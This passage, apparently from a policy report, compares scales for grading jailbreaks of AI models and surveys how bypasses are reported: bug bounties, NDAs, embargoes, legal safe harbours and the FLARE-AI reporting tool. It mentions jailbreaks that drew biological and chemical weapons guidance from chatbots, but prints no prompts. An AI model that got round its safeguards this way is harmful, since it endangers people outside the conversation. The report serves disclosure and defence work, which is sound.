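| Does it work on long conversations and agentic tasks? | No separate axis | Depth | Not counted |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis | Not counted |
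| How easily can other people get the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not counted |
| How many vendors and models does it affect? | Not counted | No separate axis | 40% of the score |

Evidence from other companies' models can move ratings on the CJS scale and under 0DIN's formula in opposite directions. A jailbreak's 0DIN score goes up if it also works on five rival products, but its capability gain on the CJS scale goes down, possibly to zero, if those products would give the same help without a jailbreak. 0DIN's formula is therefore better for spotting an industry-wide weakness, such as the fiction technique in the 2025 CERT warning. The CJS scale is better for deciding whether one company needs to act urgently, provided the assessor has measured the capability gain fairly.

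CNAS's depth axis would be a useful addition to either. A jailbreak that gets one answer about a software flaw is less dangerous than one that keeps working while an agent finds the flaw, writes the exploit and tests it. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 took only hours to develop for single messages but days to extend to agentic tasks, so the second kind is also harder for an attacker to develop.

### Lessons from grading software flaws

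Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber welcomes a common scale for jailbreaks but warns that companies and governments relied too heavily on CVSS. A CVSS base score measures how bad a flaw could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision procedure that considers more context.

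The CJS scale avoids part of this problem because two of its axes estimate how soon a jailbreak could lead to a real attack. Anthropic's response plans also account for active use. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. The company would begin deploying preliminary protections against such a jailbreak as soon as it confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

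Resilient Cyber's other concern is that the same jailbreak matters far more on a model that controls a company's live systems than on a customer-service bot. This gap is serious for businesses that build their own products on a model, but less so for a consumer chatbot, whose provider knows which tools it has and can fix it for everyone at once.

Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies controlling the scale that grades their own products, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP to run it. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI flaws, which had reached version 0.8 by the summer. The essay's author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the choice, but the concern is reasonable. Anthropic drafted its scale in the weeks after a dispute over its own model, and the rule about capability gain would favour Anthropic's side if Anthropic's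 tests were right. However, Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass, is helping to draft the scale.

### Developments since July

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. Such tests can show officials how dangerous a model would be if its guardrails failed, but to judge a particular jailbreak, officials also need to know how much of the model's hacking ability it unblocks. CNAS had recommended that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and grade it. The grade would determine the response, which could range from an ordinary patch, through identity checks for access, to cutting off the public.

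The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks in November. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026), the system considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes, which suggests that the two proposals are related but doesn't prove it. In late November, Anthropic still described its own version as an early draft.

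## How bypasses are reported to companies

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a leading chatbot to answer almost any question about biological weapons. The company can't assess the jailbreak or fix the weakness behind it until it knows about it, but posting the jailbreak online would let anyone copy it. The researcher's other options depend mostly on which company runs the chatbot and which subject the jailbreak covers.

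### The companies' channels

Private bug bounties pay the most for reports of bypasses. In July 2026, OpenAI made its bounty for biological jailbreaks permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers have to apply, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to share what they find. The jailbreak also has to be universal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the earlier version, required a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions in a new chat without triggering moderation, and promised the full reward only to the first person to find one.

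Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* has similar terms and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak on biological threats. Participants get free access to a model with Anthropic's current classifiers.

Most other jailbreaks don't qualify for a reward. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems such as prompt injection against AI agents, but excluded jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty and asks people to report them by e-mail instead.

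The table compares the main channels in the second half of 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are the source for Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

| Company | Where to report a jailbreak | Top reward for a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private bounty for biology | $50,000 | Application and NDA |
| Anthropic | Private bounty for biology | $35,000 | Application and NDA |
| Anthropic | Programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Open to anyone, no NDA |
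| Google | Feedback tools inside the product | None | No promise of action |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme | None | – |
| SpaceXAI | E-mail address | None | Excluded from its bounty |

Google does pay for other AI flaws. According to SecurityWeek, it introduced a dedicated reward programme for them in October 2025, with base rewards of up to $20,000.

The private bounties can pay poorly for the work involved. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's cascade with a probe. If one of them had found a universal jailbreak in the last hour and earned $35,000, the group would have averaged about $20 an hour, not counting smaller awards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI pays up to $30,000, before bonuses, for an ordinary critical security flaw in its main products, but that an exceptional one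 can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI's jailbreak reward falls between the two base amounts.

Researchers can also earn money from contests run by other companies. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models.

### Secrecy and self-grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to the NDAs. Participants in Anthropic's bounty may say that it exists and that they take part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, replies and findings. Neither NDA clearly allows participants to warn a competitor if their jailbreak also works on its model.

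Anthropic is much more open about ordinary security flaws than about jailbreaks. In its security bounty's rules, it says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. When it finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch comes out, whereas its jailbreak NDA has no such time limit.

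Some secrecy is justified even after a repair, because a slightly altered version of the jailbreak may still work, or the original may work on another company's model. That is a reason to withhold the prompt, but not to hide that a jailbreak existed or how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a reasonable compromise, in which NDAs would cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies.

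Critics object to companies grading jailbreaks of their own models. Anthropic sets rewards using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate a jailbreak's answers are, and it alone decides what counts as substantial harmful information. Companies advertise that outside testers failed to break their models, so they have a reason to grade successes harshly. In FAR.AI's experience, developers listen to its reports but dispute how severe the bypasses are and set their own timetables for fixing them.

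This is good evidence of a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show how often companies grade unfairly. Outsiders can't easily find out while the reports and rubrics are secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want companies to publish rubrics detailed enough for an expert to apply, and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could do this without revealing its test questions.

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form for biological jailbreaks, so their complaint that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to report one safely is too strong in Anthropic's case. The complaint fits SpaceXAI better. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper e-mailed the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Mindgard at first received only an automated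 response from OpenAI, too.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to companies' silence about jailbreak reports. A company may prefer not to acknowledge a report because a record that it knew about a danger could later help someone prove negligence. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would limit AI companies' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. The testimony shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report for this reason. Companies could also be silent because their safety teams are small and have too many reports to answer.

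### Is a jailbreak a bug?

Google argues that a bug bounty is the wrong format for problems with a model's content. In its view, fixing them takes long-term work by people from several disciplines, and reports made inside the product support that work better. OpenAI gave a similar reason in an older version of its bounty page on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs such programmes, where it wrote that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed."

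Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after the developer has seen only a few examples. The evidence partly supports both sides. Anthropic blocked nearly all uses of Amazon's technique in less than three weeks, but Mindgard says small changes were enough to get past OpenAI's fixes.

Even if Google is right that repairs take years, its feedback tools are poorly suited to collecting the information needed for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the tools and found that a user can mark a reply as offensive, unsafe or harmful, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track what happens next. Another form lets users report unlawful content, but warns that Google may take no action. Both forms cover a single reply, and neither has a place to explain a method that would produce hundreds of similar replies.

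### Embargoes in software security

For decades, software security has used a compromise between keeping flaws secret and publishing them immediately. When the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), founded in 1988, receives a report of a flaw, it contacts the companies whose products are affected. The companies repair the flaw during an embargo, a limited period in which everyone involved keeps the details private. CERT/CC then publishes an advisory. The publication deadline gives companies a reason to act, and no single company can suppress the finding permanently.

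The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has used this process for jailbreaks. Before it published its 2025 warning about two techniques that worked on most leading chatbots, it gave five of the companies 50 days' notice but gave X only 17.

A jailbreak is harder to fit into this process because it may never be fully patched. A software company can usually correct the faulty code and check that the attack no longer works. A chatbot provider can block the reported prompt and many variations of it, but can't be sure it has blocked them all, so there is no clear date after which publication is safe.

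Publishing a jailbreak also protects potential victims less than publishing a software flaw does. A business that learns about a flaw in its software can install the patch or switch the software off. But most of the people endangered by a biological jailbreak are not users of the chatbot, and they have nothing to install. Publishing such a jailbreak mainly pressures the company and informs researchers and officials, and a general description can do much of that.

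A deadline is also hard to set when one jailbreak affects every vendor. Suppose eight companies each have an independent 90% chance of finishing their repairs in time. The chance that all eight finish is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

If a jailbreak works on several companies' products, publishing the prompt on the agreed date would probably expose at least one product that hasn't been repaired. Waiting for every company would let the slowest one delay publication indefinitely. If the jailbreak also works on models with published weights, nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

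A chatbot provider's fix reaches every user at once, which is an advantage over ordinary software. A fairly short embargo could therefore work for many jailbreaks, as long as the full prompt stays private afterwards.

### The legal risk to testers

People who test jailbreaks outside an approved programme usually break the provider's usage policy, because they are trying to get restricted content. The most immediate risk is losing their account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. They proposed a safe harbour, a guarantee not to punish people who test in good faith and follow certain rules.

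Security researchers already have some protection from prosecution. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. But it is unclear whether persuading a chatbot to describe a poison counts as security research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing of its models, and that company policies often discouraged it.

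In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy, but the policy excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models. On the same page, Anthropic invites people to e-mail it jailbreaks with enough detail to reproduce them. Someone who does so has probably done the kind of testing that the promise doesn't cover. Anthropic may not intend to sue such people, but a cautious researcher or a university's lawyers would want that in writing.

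In January 2026, HackerOne, the platform that runs Anthropic's bounties, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). There is little sign so far that the leading developers have adopted it. According to its record, a disclosure programme that Anthropic has since closed had adopted HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research. The record's field for the AI version is blank, which does not mean that Anthropic refused to adopt it. HackerOne's protections also have limits. For example, it does not count research done for extortion as good faith.

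Governments have so far mostly given companies advice. On 15 July 2026, agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Japan published a joint guide to running a disclosure programme, which includes safe-harbour wording, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). That wording helps people who test models only if a company adopts it and applies it to jailbreaks.

A company's safe harbour can't protect a tester from every law. If a jailbroken image model produces sexual pictures of children, even keeping one as evidence may be a crime. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that few reporting systems warn researchers about this risk.

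### FLARE-AI and sharing between companies

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had 7 to 53 fields. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher whose jailbreak works on a dozen products might need a day or more to fill in all the forms.

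FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, is meant to replace existing reporting forms with a single one. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the software directs the person to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise, the person fills in six required fields and any optional ones they choose, then selects who should receive the report. The software suggests developers, government agencies and incident databases based on the products named. It doesn't keep a central copy, which would be a target for anyone looking for unfixed jailbreaks.

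CERT/CC is one place to report a bypass. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts review the report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think this is warranted. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for software flaws, and publish a note about it.

At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try early versions with real flaws the researchers had found, and improved the form in response. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI also can't make a company respond. Sending a working jailbreak to many recipients at once is also risky because any of them could leak it.

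Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house. It would check submitters' identities, grade jailbreaks by a common standard, notify every affected company under an embargo, and pay researchers from a fund that the companies finance. CNAS proposes that the US government do much of this work, including deciding when to make a jailbreak public. Anthropic has agreed to take part in a federal clearing house for cybersecurity flaws, set up under an executive order of 2 June 2026.

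Companies can also warn each other directly. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed early on that developers tell one another about significant risks and how to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, but sharing under a private agreement would be hard to see from outside. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for public figures on how much the members use the agreement.
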